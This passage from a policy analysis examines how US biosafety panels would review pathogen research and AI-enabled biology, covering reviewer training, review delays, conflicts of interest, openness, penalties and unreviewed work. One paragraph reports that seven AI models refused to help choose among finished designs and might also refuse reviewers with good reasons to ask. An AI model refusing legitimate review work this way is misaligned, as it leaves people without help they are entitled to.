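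Biosafety professionals disagree about how formal their qualifications should be. ABSA International asked NIH to provide continuing training, starting before any new rules take effect, but strongly opposed requiring biosafety officers to hold advanced degrees or credentials, even though it awards credentials itself. It argued that many people can't qualify until the middle of their careers, that some can't afford to, and that a small program may not need someone with those qualifications. One respondent to its surveys, however, wanted an outside organization to train committee members and safety officers, and wanted credentialed staff with no other duties, so that institutions couldn't give the job to someone who was unqualified and already busy.

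Another respondent complained that people understand the existing NIH Guidelines less well than they once did and now treat an agent's risk group and a laboratory's biosafety level as interchangeable. If this one respondent's impression is right, some reviewers need help with the basics of biosafety before they take on machine learning.

### Whether training leads to better decisions

Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommends mandatory training in dual-use risks for members of institutional committees. Zhang calls the support for stronger institutional oversight "consensus-based", meaning that authoritative guidance agrees on it. Experiments or observational studies would be better evidence, but most existing ones concern laboratory workers.

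In Azerbaijan, 196 trainees from 12 laboratories took annual refresher courses in biosafety and biosecurity in 2013 and 2014. *Implementation and evaluation of a training program* reports that the median test score rose from 30% to 75% during the first year's course and from 57% to 82% during the second. If many of the same people attended both years, they forgot some of what they learned but retained much of it, which supports yearly training. However, a knowledge test taken right after a course can't show whether trainees make better decisions months later.

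*Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* comes closer to measuring behavior. It compares the safety practices that laboratory staff from 22 countries reported before and after a course. In laboratories that set up a safety committee after the course, positive answers rose from 27% to 82%. In those that never had a committee, they rose less, from 30% to 63%, but this group had only nine respondents. Having a biosafety officer made little difference to the answers.

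The survey does not establish that committees make training more effective. The staff were reporting on their own laboratories, and managers who support safety are more likely both to set up a committee and to pay for improvements. Respondents most often mentioned lack of money as an obstacle, followed by lack of support from management.

Research ethics committees, which protect study participants, are a closer comparison because their members also judge other people's proposals. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees*, a literature review, finds that training is necessary for good opinions but not sufficient. It identifies reviewers' lack of scientific and ethical competence as a main reason quality varies. It also recommends that committees look back at past decisions, discuss difficult cases, compare notes with other committees and get feedback from researchers.

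None of these studies tested whether a course helps a panel judge AI-enabled biology. It would not be hard to test this by giving trained and untrained panels the same sample applications, some with hidden problems, such as a harmless-sounding model whose training data include measurements of how a dangerous virus spreads. Researchers could then compare how many problems each panel finds and how many harmless projects it wrongly delays. Until someone does this, a certificate of training is weak evidence that a reviewer can judge these projects.

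### Bringing in outside knowledge

The simplest remedy is to add an AI specialist to the local panel. This could work well at a large university with a strong computational biology department, and the specialist could learn how the institution's own laboratories use their models. But the person who understands a model best may have helped build it. Under NIH's draft, members can't vote on projects they take part in, though they can answer the committee's questions. The July policy also bars conflicts of interest on an IRE. A small college would have more trouble finding a specialist, and Walsh and Gronvall suspected that few virologists even used AI routinely.

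Zhang recommends a shared national advisory panel for difficult cases, which would let many institutions use the same experts. Unlike the ITPRB, the panel could answer questions about models. It could also publish its reasoning so that other committees wouldn't have to ask the same questions. The local committee would still make the decision and check conditions in the laboratory.

For AI models, having local reviewers refer difficult cases to a national panel looks like the best available option, because the hardest questions about a model are the same wherever its developers work. But local reviewers would still need some training to recognize difficult cases, and a national panel can also lack expertise. In 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee, recommended the changes that led to the 2024 policy, and some virologists objected that it had drawn on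 too little expertise in virology. In November 2024, NIH asked the same board to recommend ways to identify and assess the risks of in silico research.

Institutions can also pay an outside company to run their biosafety committee. NIH's draft recognizes this arrangement and would require institutions to disclose it. A company with many clients could afford specialists whom no single client would hire, and those specialists would see many similar projects. The company would be less familiar with each laboratory, though the committee would still need members from the surrounding community. One respondent to ABSA International's surveys feared that an administrator with no laboratory experience might "rubber stamp" approvals. That could happen on any committee, but an institution may find it harder to notice when it has hired outside reviewers.

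AI might supply some of the missing expertise. In *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) consider using AI this way in biosafety committees and those that oversee research on people and animals. They argue that AI can't properly assess a laboratory's staff, rooms and equipment. Reviewers could also come to rely on AI summaries and lose the ability to judge applications themselves. If the applicant and the committee used models from the same company, the committee's model might rate the application too highly because it resembles the model's own writing. Hosseini and colleagues are especially worried about automated laboratories, where a hacked or biased AI reviewer could approve dangerous work by another AI system.

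Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and some of its authors work for Advarra, a company that sells review services. They do accept that AI could find similar past applications to help a committee decide consistently, compare a proposed genetic change with published research, or look for problems human reviewers had missed. The University of Pittsburgh has tried using AI to screen applications for animal research before its human experts review them. On average, at least 80% of the errors the software flagged were real, though it had trouble with tables. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the software missed, which matters more for safety.

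The objection about local conditions is much weaker when a committee reviews a model, because the code, training data and test results are all digital. ABLE suggests that AI could help with a skill many panels lack, since the leading models chose among finished designs better than the experts did. But seven of the models refused to work on such designs at all, and they might also refuse a reviewer with a good reason to ask.

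Confidentiality is another obstacle. Hosseini and colleagues want committees to use only validated tools that run on the institution's own computers, so that sensitive applications stay within the institution. A university can do this with an open model, but none of the four open models that Cai and colleagues tested averaged more than 0.38 at choosing designs. Newer open models may be better, and a committee could test one on old applications whose outcomes it knows. Hosseini and colleagues would also bar AI from voting or counting toward a quorum. They suggest that software check for consistency and overlooked problems after the human reviewers have finished, which would make it harder for members to adopt the software's conclusions as their own.

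## How long review takes and what delay costs

Even a panel with all the right experts can take so long that researchers abandon useful work or bypass the review. Studies of research ethics boards give some support to the common assumption that a campus committee answers within weeks while a government panel takes months. But in two long delays to American pathogen research, the government stopped projects before it had anyone ready to review them.

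### Biosafety committees and the old federal panel

Published turnaround times for institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) are rare. One comes from Massachusetts General Hospital, where researchers needed stricter containment to handle samples containing the COVID-19 virus. *Establishment of a pediatric COVID-19 biorepository* reports that the committee approved their plan within two weeks in spring 2020. That is probably closer to a best case than an average, because the committee was putting COVID-19 proposals first. NIH could easily find the average by asking committees to record in their public minutes when each registration arrived.

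The federal record is easier to find. ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives the outcomes for the four projects that the health department's old committee reviewed.

| Project | Year referred | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 bird flu viruses spread through the air | 2018 | Approved with changes; money released in 2019 |
| How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | 2018 | Approved with changes; money released in 2019 |
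| A network of influenza research centers | 2019 | NIH funded the project without its work on enhanced pathogens |
| Not disclosed | 2024 | NIH funded none of it |

The two approved projects had passed scientific review in 2013. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and the researchers had to spend the money on other work. They waited more than four years for permission to resume. NIH's support for the mammal project ended in August 2020, so the wait lasted at least twice as long as the funded work that followed.

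The committee wasn't responsible for most of that wait, because the health department didn't adopt its review procedure until December 2017. ASPR gives only the years of referral and release, so the review itself could have taken anything from a few weeks to nearly two years.

Four referrals in about six years can't have created a long queue. By comparison, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the older dual-use policies, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Most of these probably fell outside the committee's much narrower definition. A national panel that had to review all of them would have needed a far larger staff.

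### The projects suspended in 2025

The second long delay began with Executive Order 14292 in May 2025. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and suspend other projects that met the order's definition. By July it had suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist and research organization, put the total at more than 40, citing reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*, and counted at least 22 awards for tuberculosis research. In a letter, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

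Most of the tuberculosis projects used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. NIH had flagged twelve of them under the part of the order that covers making a microbe resistant to useful treatments. Treatment Action Group argues that the researchers were studying resistance that already exists, and that some were trying to weaken the bacterium.

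NIH's staff had proposed a shorter list. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency complained that staff had "inappropriately" judged which projects were dangerous, when they had been told to list any that might be. Memoli then ordered them to submit the full list. The *Washington Post* reported, according to Treatment Action Group, that this added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers had considered safe.

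Some critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list too. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the list included almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed such research, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu. If Ebright is right, NIH delayed many harmless projects and let the ones that worried people most continue.

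In July 2026 flagged projects were still on hold, waiting partly for the independent third-party review body (ITPRB). ASPR's page for ITPRB reviews lists none so far. According to the page, a federally funded research and development center, an outside organization that does long-term work for the government, will administer the ITPRB, with details to follow. A project suspended in July 2025 and still on hold in early December 2026 would have waited nearly 17 months, though it isn't clear how many have waited that long.

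Treatment Action Group warned that the suspensions would interrupt the search for new drugs and vaccines and threaten jobs in ten states. In a letter about the order, ASM argued that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease. Both groups wanted the suspensions lifted, and they were predicting losses rather than measuring them. The tuberculosis researchers still have a strong case, because the disease kills more than a million people a year and many of the suspended studies seem to have posed little danger to the public.

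### The move to a single ethics board

Research ethics boards offer the closest comparison to moving biosafety review from local panels to a central one. A medical study at twenty American hospitals could once need approval from twenty boards. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* summarizes earlier research that found these separate reviews slow, costly and sometimes contradictory. In January 2018 NIH began requiring a single board for most of the multisite studies it funded, and a similar rule followed in 2020 for most federally funded research.

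The change did not remove local review. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes a March 2022 workshop where 63 invited specialists discussed what had gone wrong. They said most institutions still made researchers submit their studies for an internal check, which at some was almost a full second review. Institutions did this because they remained responsible for the research on their premises and needed to know whether they had the staff and equipment for it.

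The lead research team also had to relay messages between the central board and every site, often without the training or money for it. Low-risk studies were affected most. Local boards had typically approved them in under two weeks, and the workshop's participants thought arranging a single review often took more effort than it saved. They wanted more exceptions to the rule.

A single board gives every site in a study the same answer. But different studies use different boards, and Green and colleagues report that the same breach of the rules can have very different consequences depending on which board oversees the study. The evidence on cost is thinner. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, which draws on the experience of a clinical trials network, concludes that planners paid too little attention to the true cost and relied too heavily on efficiency to judge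 the system. But coordinating teams got noticeably better at the process after going through it once.

None of this shows whether single review is faster. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* noted in 2019 that little data had been published on the change, and the 2022 workshop collected opinions instead of approval times. Researchers abroad have measured some approval times directly.

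*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports how long centers waited for approval of a study of brain injuries. The median was 50 days for centers that needed only local approval and 138 for those that needed central approval. Among centers that needed central approval, the median was 98 days where one approval covered every center in the country, and 189 where other centers also had to complete an extensive local review.

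A hospital committee in Mozambique shows a similar pattern. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* reports an average of 56 days for the committee's approvals and 161 days for the 40 studies that also needed national review. The location of the review may not explain the whole gap in either case, because the studies sent to the national committee may have been more complicated, and European countries differ in more than where their review boards are located.

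Central review can also be quick. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's ethics committee took an average of 15 working days to approve studies, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. Both this committee and the Massachusetts biosafety committee that took two weeks were dealing with emergencies.

The slowest arrangements in these studies added a second full review to the first, as the July 2026 policy does with the institutional review entity (IRE) and the ITPRB. Single ethics boards were supposed to save time by replacing many reviews of the same study, but the policy can't save time that way because most laboratory projects have only one local review. The second review may still be worth having for a project that could start a pandemic, but it will almost certainly add time.

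The comparison is limited because ethics boards protect study participants and handle many routine applications, while a panel for dangerous pathogens would see few projects, and a mistake could harm people who never agreed to the risk. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* explains that concern about single ethics boards has centered on local conditions. Those conditions also matter in a virus laboratory, but much less for an AI model, so single review suits models better than it suits many of the medical studies that now require it.

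### How a broad trigger creates a queue

Waiting times depend on which projects a panel has to review. Suppose, using invented numbers, a country's scientists propose 200 biology projects a month and one central panel can review an average of 10. The trigger for review determines how many of the 200 go to the panel.

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, projects arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average. The average time from referral to decision, in months, is

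$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the number of projects the panel can review each month and $\lambda$ is the smaller number it receives. With 8 referrals a month, for example, the average is 1/(10 − 8), or half a month. The formula stops working once referrals reach the panel's capacity, so the last two rows of the table assume that projects arrive at a steady rate and show the backlog after a year.

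| Share of projects referred (invented) | Referrals a month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 5 days |
| 4% | 8 | 15 days |
| 4.5% | 9 | 30 days |
| 4.75% | 9.5 | 60 days |
| 6% | 12 | Keeps growing; after a year, 24 projects are waiting, or about 72 days of work |
| 10% | 20 | Keeps growing; after a year, 120 projects are waiting, or a full year of work |

Doubling the share from 2% to 4% adds ten days. Raising it from 4% to 4.75% adds another 45, because a panel that is almost always busy has little spare time to catch up when it falls behind. If the share goes above 5%, the panel never catches up.

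Now suppose ten local panels replace the central one, each able to review one project a month, so that total capacity is the same. If scientists refer 4% of projects, each local panel receives 0.8 a month, and the average time to a decision is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five months. That is ten times the central panel's average, because each small panel takes longer to review a project and can't pass work to an idle panel. At 6%, the local panels fall behind, as the central one did.

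Real local committees are probably much faster than this, because there are so many of them that their combined capacity far exceeds any national panel's. But the example still shows that moving review closer to the laboratory doesn't shorten the wait by itself. If a trigger sends reviewers more projects than they can handle, a backlog will form whether the reviewers are local or national.

Nobody can yet predict the ITPRB's workload with much confidence. The old committee's trigger covered research "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pathogens. *High-Risk Research*, a 2023 report by the audit office GAO, notes that some people could read this as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". The new policy's "non-trivial likelihood" sounds like a lower bar, and an anxious scientist has good reason to refer anything doubtful. If NIH had suspended all 172 additional awards that Memoli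 flagged, the total number of suspensions under the same order would have risen about fivefold. Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said that agencies could apply the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

A narrower trigger would shorten the queue but could miss dangerous work, so making the trigger precise would help more. The Institute for Progress's *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) suggests that NIH set measurable thresholds where it can, such as for how tightly an influenza strain binds to its target on a cell, and employ forecasters to estimate how likely an experiment is to cross them. The data trigger for AI models needs the same precision, or harmless enzyme models could fill the queue.

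### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

An extra month of careful review is worthwhile if it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. A month in a queue causes just as much harm, but nobody examines the project during that time. Much of the delay in the two American cases was time spent in a queue.

Long waits can also make research less safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) warns that restrictions could push scientists to move to countries with looser rules or to private institutions that federal oversight doesn't reach. A scientist who expects a two-year wait has more reason to leave than one who expects an answer in a month.

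Rushing a decision is most dangerous when nobody can reverse it. A laboratory can resume a delayed experiment, although people may die because of the delay if the work is urgent. But suppose a university asks a panel to review a finished biological AI model, and the panel has 90 days to answer, as the ITPRB does for laboratory projects. If the developers publish the weights on day 30, the panel could still be deciding whether to restrict them two months later, after people around the world have copied them.

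A federal agency can hold up a laboratory project by withholding the grant. A team that has already trained its model may need no more money to release it, so the rules must require developers to wait for the reviewers' decision as well as set the reviewers a deadline. Reviewing the project before training would shorten the wait, since the panel could work while the team was still preparing its data.

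### Ways to shorten the wait

Applicants account for some of the delay. In the Mozambican study, more than 90% of applications needed corrections or more information, and researchers took an average of 36 days to respond to the committee's comments. The committee then took three days to give final approval. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that 14 sites in one study took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, while their ethics boards took 14 days to approve them. Clearer forms and a helpdesk, which the Institute for Progress also recommends, could save weeks without weakening the review.

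Delegating routine cases to one or two reviewers, as NIH proposes for lower-risk laboratory work, may save less time than its supporters hope. At the World Health Organization, studies reviewed by two members took an average of 14 working days to approve, compared with about 19 for the full committee. Under both processes, about seven of those days were spent waiting for a reply to the committee's comments. The faster review also removes the chance that another member would notice something unusual.

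An expedited track helps urgent projects but makes others wait longer unless the panel gets more staff. It also reduces scrutiny when the pressure to approve is greatest. The Institute for Progress would go further and exempt some work on treatments and vaccines from the extra review during a declared public health emergency. It would limit the exemption to the pathogen causing the emergency and similar variants, and end it when the emergency ended. A vaguer exemption could cover almost any virus research.

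Deadlines put useful pressure on reviewers but don't give them more time. *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* found that a Kenyan committee with a 14-day target for COVID-19 studies took a median of 19 days to give its first response, down from two months before the pandemic. Someone also has to decide what happens when reviewers miss a deadline. Automatic approval would let dangerous projects through whenever the panel was overloaded, while automatic refusal would punish scientists for the panel's delays. The ITPRB's 90-day limit triggers neither, so a project whose review is late keeps waiting.

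Provisional approval lets the safer parts of a project begin while reviewers consider the rest. NIH did something similar when it funded the influenza centers but not their work on enhanced pathogens. A team designing a vaccine could start with particles that can't reproduce, and a team building an AI model could train it on harmless data. If a model is already finished, a panel could give a few verified users access to it on the developer's servers but forbid publishing the weights until the review ends. This would preserve much of the model's immediate value, though somebody could still steal the weights, and the panel might find it harder to refuse a release once scientists depended on the model.

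## Independence, openness, penalties and coverage

A panel may struggle to refuse approval once scientists depend on a model, but some panels have reasons to approve from the start. Their members may work for the university that wants the grant, or for the agency that has already decided the research is worth funding. Reviewers are hard to hold to account if they gain from approval or if nobody outside can see their decisions. They also can't do their job if applicants face no penalty for false answers, and some people's work is never reviewed.

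### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

By 2006 the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had allowed the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka to work in a BSL-3 laboratory with a DNA copy of the Ebola virus's genome that lacked two proteins critical for growth. NIH, which funded the research, required a BSL-4 laboratory. According to CIDRAP News' *Wisconsin lab broke Ebola rules, watchdog group says* (2007), the mistake was discovered only because Kawaoka asked to move the work to a BSL-2 laboratory, which is less secure. The university's biological safety officer, Jan Klein, asked NIH for guidance, and the university stopped the work in October 2006.

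The university had about a dozen BSL-3 laboratories but no BSL-4 laboratory, so following NIH's rule meant sending the project elsewhere, and it went to Canada. Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, the watchdog group that publicized the case, suggested that the university had favored a star researcher it wanted to keep. Klein denied this and said that the committee had done the required risk assessment, The EDU Ledger reported.

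The risk assessment may have been reasonable. An official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that Ebola's genetic material was much less hazardous than the virus, and that CDC scientists worked with the material outside BSL-4 laboratories. The committee seems to have broken a rule without putting anyone in serious danger. Still, a committee whose institution had a BSL-4 laboratory would have had less to lose from reading the rule strictly.

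Federal reviewers missed the problem too. NIH had funded the project, and CDC inspectors had toured the laboratory without objecting. The CDC didn't regulate that kind of material, so its inspectors weren't enforcing NIH's containment rule.

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules do little about this kind of pressure. They stop committee members from voting on their own projects, but everyone on the payroll has some interest in the university's grants. Community members are there partly to provide a more detached view. However, at UW-Madison a vice chancellor appoints the committee. NIH (2026) also only recommends, in its draft template for committee minutes, that at least one outsider be present for a vote, so a committee could approve a risky project without one.

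Government agencies have similar conflicts. NIH both funds and runs laboratories, and in June 2015 its own IBC approved a proposed mpox (formerly monkeypox) experiment. According to Axios (2024), the plan was to insert segments of a lethal strain into a more transmissible one. When a House committee asked about the project in 2023, officials replied that nobody had formally proposed it. The health department eventually admitted that the team had received approval.

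The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024) concludes that NIH's infectious disease institute "cannot be trusted to oversee its own research of pathogens". The committee's Republican leaders were promoting their own plan to reform NIH at the time, so this conclusion isn't neutral. The IBC's approval doesn't prove that it misjudged the risk, but officials gave Congress false information about that decision even though the IBC had recorded it in its minutes.

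### When a funder decides whether to ask for outside review

The best-known federal failure concerns NIH's grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, an audit by the health department's inspector general, covered three awards worth about $8 million. NIH could have referred the research to the department's outside reviewers, but decided that the work wasn't reasonably expected to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Instead, it added a special condition to the awards, but gave EcoHealth limited guidance on how to comply.

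In 2018 and 2019, researchers in Wuhan infected mice with viruses that combined genes from several bat coronaviruses. One of these viruses unexpectedly made the mice sicker than a natural bat virus did. A progress report on the work was late, and NIH didn't follow up until nearly two years after the report was due. NIH then concluded that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately.

EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and disagrees with NIH's reading of the experiment, and the auditors made no scientific judgment of their own. According to The Intercept (2023), NIH and prominent scientists say these experiments could not have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, because the viruses were too distantly related to the one that did. The audit is still good evidence of weak monitoring. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns,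 emails show* reports that an ad hoc group of NIH scientists vetted the proposal informally in 2016. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but its account draws on government emails.

The Federal Select Agent Program has stronger legal powers than any other part of the American system, but in 2017 the audit office GAO found that it was not structurally independent of every laboratory it oversaw and had not assessed the risks of that arrangement. The program also couldn't be sure that its reviews targeted the riskiest activities. By contrast, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees laboratories that handle pathogens, is an independent government agency, according to ASIS (2018), an association of security professionals.

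Government laboratories have also made serious mistakes. Food Safety News (2017) reports that a Defense Department laboratory accidentally shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. In 2014, NIH found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on its campus. A central reviewer that was lenient with government laboratories would therefore miss some of the most dangerous work.

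The July 2026 policy partly addresses the EcoHealth problem. Funding agencies must now send the independent third-party review body (ITPRB) the attestations for proposals they are considering, including those in which scientists answered no. This lets the ITPRB look for projects that an agency failed to refer. ITPRB members must confirm they have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set up the ITPRB and can reject its advice.

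The ITPRB also depends on information from people who want the project to go ahead. The institutional review entity (IRE) writes the risk-benefit assessment with the scientist whose work it is assessing. This helps get the technical details right, but an IRE that has helped write the case for a project may find it hard to judge that project impartially. The ITPRB could ask a specialist with no connection to the institution to check the assessment.

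AI companies' internal reviews have the most direct conflict, since the executives who approve a model's release are also responsible for the company's revenue.

### What outsiders can see

Openness can expose mistakes that independent reviewers miss, and committees may be more careful when they know outsiders will read their reasons. NIH's draft policy would make local review much more open.

| Record | How often | Who receives it |
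|---|---|---|
| IBC minutes | Every meeting since June 2025 | Anyone, on the institution's website |
| List of IBC members (draft policy) | Kept up to date | Anyone, on the institution's website |
| Reports of accidents and other incidents (draft policy) | Every incident | Anyone, on the institution's website; NIH also gets the serious ones |
| The ITPRB's recommendations | Once a year | The public |
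| Funding agencies' reports on projects the ITPRB reviewed | Once a year | Senior White House officials |
| Institutions' reports of privately funded work that is or may be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research | Once a year | The institution's main federal life sciences funder |

Outsiders usually have to request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept published correspondence between NIH and the University of Wisconsin about work with H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The university had restricted the use of needles and other sharp instruments to giving animals drugs or drawing blood, with two people present. NIH accepted the changes and agreed that the research could resume. Any laboratory doing similar work could learn from these changes and shouldn't have to rely on a journalist to find out about them.

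Under the draft, institutions would post every report online, even for incidents too minor to send to NIH. A mouse bite in a BSL-2 laboratory might appear beside a possible infection in a BSL-3 laboratory. Institutions would still report to NIH any incident at the two highest containment levels, any infection a worker may have caught in the laboratory, and any failure to get the committee's approval.

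Publishing incidents could discourage staff from reporting near misses. A university that posts forty incidents may have a better reporting culture than one that posts three, but a newspaper or donor could easily conclude the opposite. NIH could reduce this risk by publishing the number of projects alongside the number of incidents and explaining that very low figures can also be a warning.

Outsiders would learn the most about how a committee thinks from its minutes. The template has space for the project, its risks, the biosafety level, the votes and any member's conflict of interest. It also calls for the committee's reasons, though not for who said what. Institutions could withhold trade secrets or details that would directly compromise security, but not the names of members, lead scientists or widely known biological agents, including select agents. An institution that hires a company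 to run its committee would have to post the minutes on its own website.

The template leaves two gaps for AI-enabled work. A committee must describe the source and nature of each genetic sequence, but the template has no entry for whether an AI model designed it. And if a university had its IBC review AI models, it could leave those discussions out of the record, because NIH lets institutions decide whether to record matters that its policy doesn't cover. A university could close both gaps by adding a line to its forms and publishing what it decides about models.

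The ITPRB has to disclose far less. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but leave out anything that might compromise national security, the safety of the research, confidential business information or people's privacy. The policy doesn't require it to give reasons or record votes. Because the report is annual, someone who disagreed with a recommendation might not learn about it until months after the money had been spent.

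Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of why an experiment could make a virus more dangerous might help someone repeat it, and the ITPRB will see more such experiments than most IBCs. But the panel could safely publish how many projects it reviewed, how long reviews took, how often agencies rejected its advice and what kinds of changes it requested. It could also let security-cleared auditors read the full files. Without these steps, the public would have to take the central panel's judgment on trust, even though anyone could read a local committee's minutes about a harmless virus.

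### What happens after a false answer

The U.S. Government policy relies on statements that researchers and institutions sign. These include negative attestations, in which a scientist states that a project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. The ITPRB "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of the negative attestations each year, so it could audit none.

The ceiling of a quarter would be hard to reach. NIH alone makes more than 58,000 research awards a year. If each came with a negative attestation, a quarter would be about 14,500, and checking them at one hour each would occupy about seven people full time. An hour isn't long to look for a hidden problem in a technical proposal. A random sample would also consist mostly of research that nobody worries about. The ITPRB would probably catch more mistakes by concentrating on projects that involve viruses, bacteria and toxins.

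A scientist or institution that breaks the policy can lose current federal funding and up to five years' eligibility for new life sciences funding. The penalties can apply to lying and also to a failure "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research". An agency may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's.

Institutions could face lawsuits too. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A false statement normally counts only if it was material, meaning important enough to influence payment. Under the July policy, institutions must certify in advance that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, which makes it harder for them to argue later that a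 false statement was immaterial. Butler Snow, a law firm, warns its clients that the certifications "carry significant enforcement risk".

### Honest answers or defensive ones

A simple calculation shows how these penalties might affect the answers. Suppose a referral delays a project and costs $C$, while being caught after a wrong "no" costs $L$. Let $a$ be the chance of an audit and $p$ the chance that the auditors would put the project in a restricted category. Somebody who cared only about their own losses would refer the project when

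$$a \times p \times L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{aL}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a referral sets one project back half a year. Under a ban, a scientist with a single project could lose five years of work, while a university with 400 federally funded projects could lose five years on each, or 2,000 project-years.

| Who is deciding | Refers if 5% of negative attestations are audited | Refers if 25% are audited |
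|---|---|---|
| The scientist | Never | When $p$ is above 40% |
| The university | When $p$ is above 0.5% | When $p$ is above 0.1% |

The same penalty could therefore tempt a scientist to risk not referring a project, and lead the university's lawyers to refer almost anything involving a microbe. The lawyers may well get their way, because the institution must confirm the scientist's answer. People also care about honesty and safety, and agencies would presumably save a total ban for flagrant cases. But the policy doesn't guarantee this, so a cautious administrator has to plan for a ban in less serious cases too.

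The new terms aren't due to appear in federal awards until January 2027, so the best evidence of their likely effect comes from other rules. In 2025 the University of Michigan put more than 270 awards on hold because new grant terms exposed it to the False Claims Act, though it hadn't been found to have done anything wrong. Undark reports that the university began releasing the awards in June, hours after the magazine sent it questions. Those grant terms concerned civil rights law, not biosafety, and it is unclear whether other universities also put awards on hold.

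Scientists may also respond by avoiding a subject. Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins immunologist who helped interview virologists about AI, believes the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The government's motives are hard to know, but the effect is plausible. An audit would not find abandoned proposals, because they produce no attestation.

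Weak penalties also cause problems. The health department's old committee received only four projects in about six years, and the audit of the EcoHealth grants recommended checking whether NIH staff were following their instructions to refer doubtful cases. Nobody risked much by failing to refer a project. The July policy increases the risk for scientists and universities, but sets no penalty for an agency or an IRE that wrongly clears a project.

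Snyder and colleagues propose an agency that would reserve severe penalties for recklessness and deliberate lies and would protect anyone who followed official advice. Guidance from the agencies that enforce the current policy could do the same, since the policy sets maximum penalties and leaves enforcement to them.

More audits would do little about AI models, because a team that only trains one can usually answer no truthfully.

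### Who is never reviewed

In the United States, review requirements apply mostly to federally funded research, with the Federal Select Agent Program as the main exception. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, points out that the government therefore has no authority over other research and often doesn't know it exists. The July policy extends some duties to privately funded projects at institutions that also receive federal money, but coverage still depends mainly on federal funding.

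| Who is doing the work | What the July policy requires |
|---|---|
| A university team with a federal grant for laboratory work | An attestation, and review if the project might be DGOF research |
| A privately funded team at a university with federal life sciences funding | The university must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research and report it every year, but the policy doesn't forbid the work |
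| A company with no federal funding | Nothing, though the policy "strongly" encourages similar review |
| A hobbyist or independent AI developer | Nothing |
| A foreign laboratory with no US funding | Nothing |
| A federally funded team in the United States that only trains models | An attestation, but normally no assessment of the model |

A privately funded team at an American university could therefore do research that the government considers too dangerous to pay for. The university would have to report the research to its main federal funder, which would treat the report as confidential business information where appropriate. A company outside the system that ignored the advice might later lose eligibility for federal grants and contracts, but this matters only to companies that want them.

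The policy says in a footnote that a nationwide ban would require further legislation, and it assigns an interagency group to explore new rules or laws, including for private research. This problem was already known in 2009, when The Scientist reported GAO's finding that no single federal agency was responsible for biosafety in all high-containment laboratories. The CDC had 1,362 registered BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, but no law helped the government track the others.

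Private researchers must still register any select agents they hold, but a new virus designed by a model might not be on the list. Screening DNA orders could catch some of these projects. According to Harvard Medical School, federally funded buyers have until July 13, 2027, to switch to certified suppliers of synthetic DNA, and until October 11, 2027, for benchtop machines. A company using its own money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

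Foreign research is even harder to oversee. The Wuhan institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years, then stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, when outsiders most wanted its records. The July policy bans American funding of research in countries of concern, which also ends any reports the grants required. A foreign laboratory that finds another funder may continue the same experiments.

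Independent AI developers can avoid review without meaning to. Someone without an employer, a grant or a laboratory could download an open biological AI model, train it further on public virus sequences and publish the result without having to tell any American institution or agency. Neither kind of panel could review the work, since internal panels cover only people at their institutions and the central panel covers only people who apply for funding.

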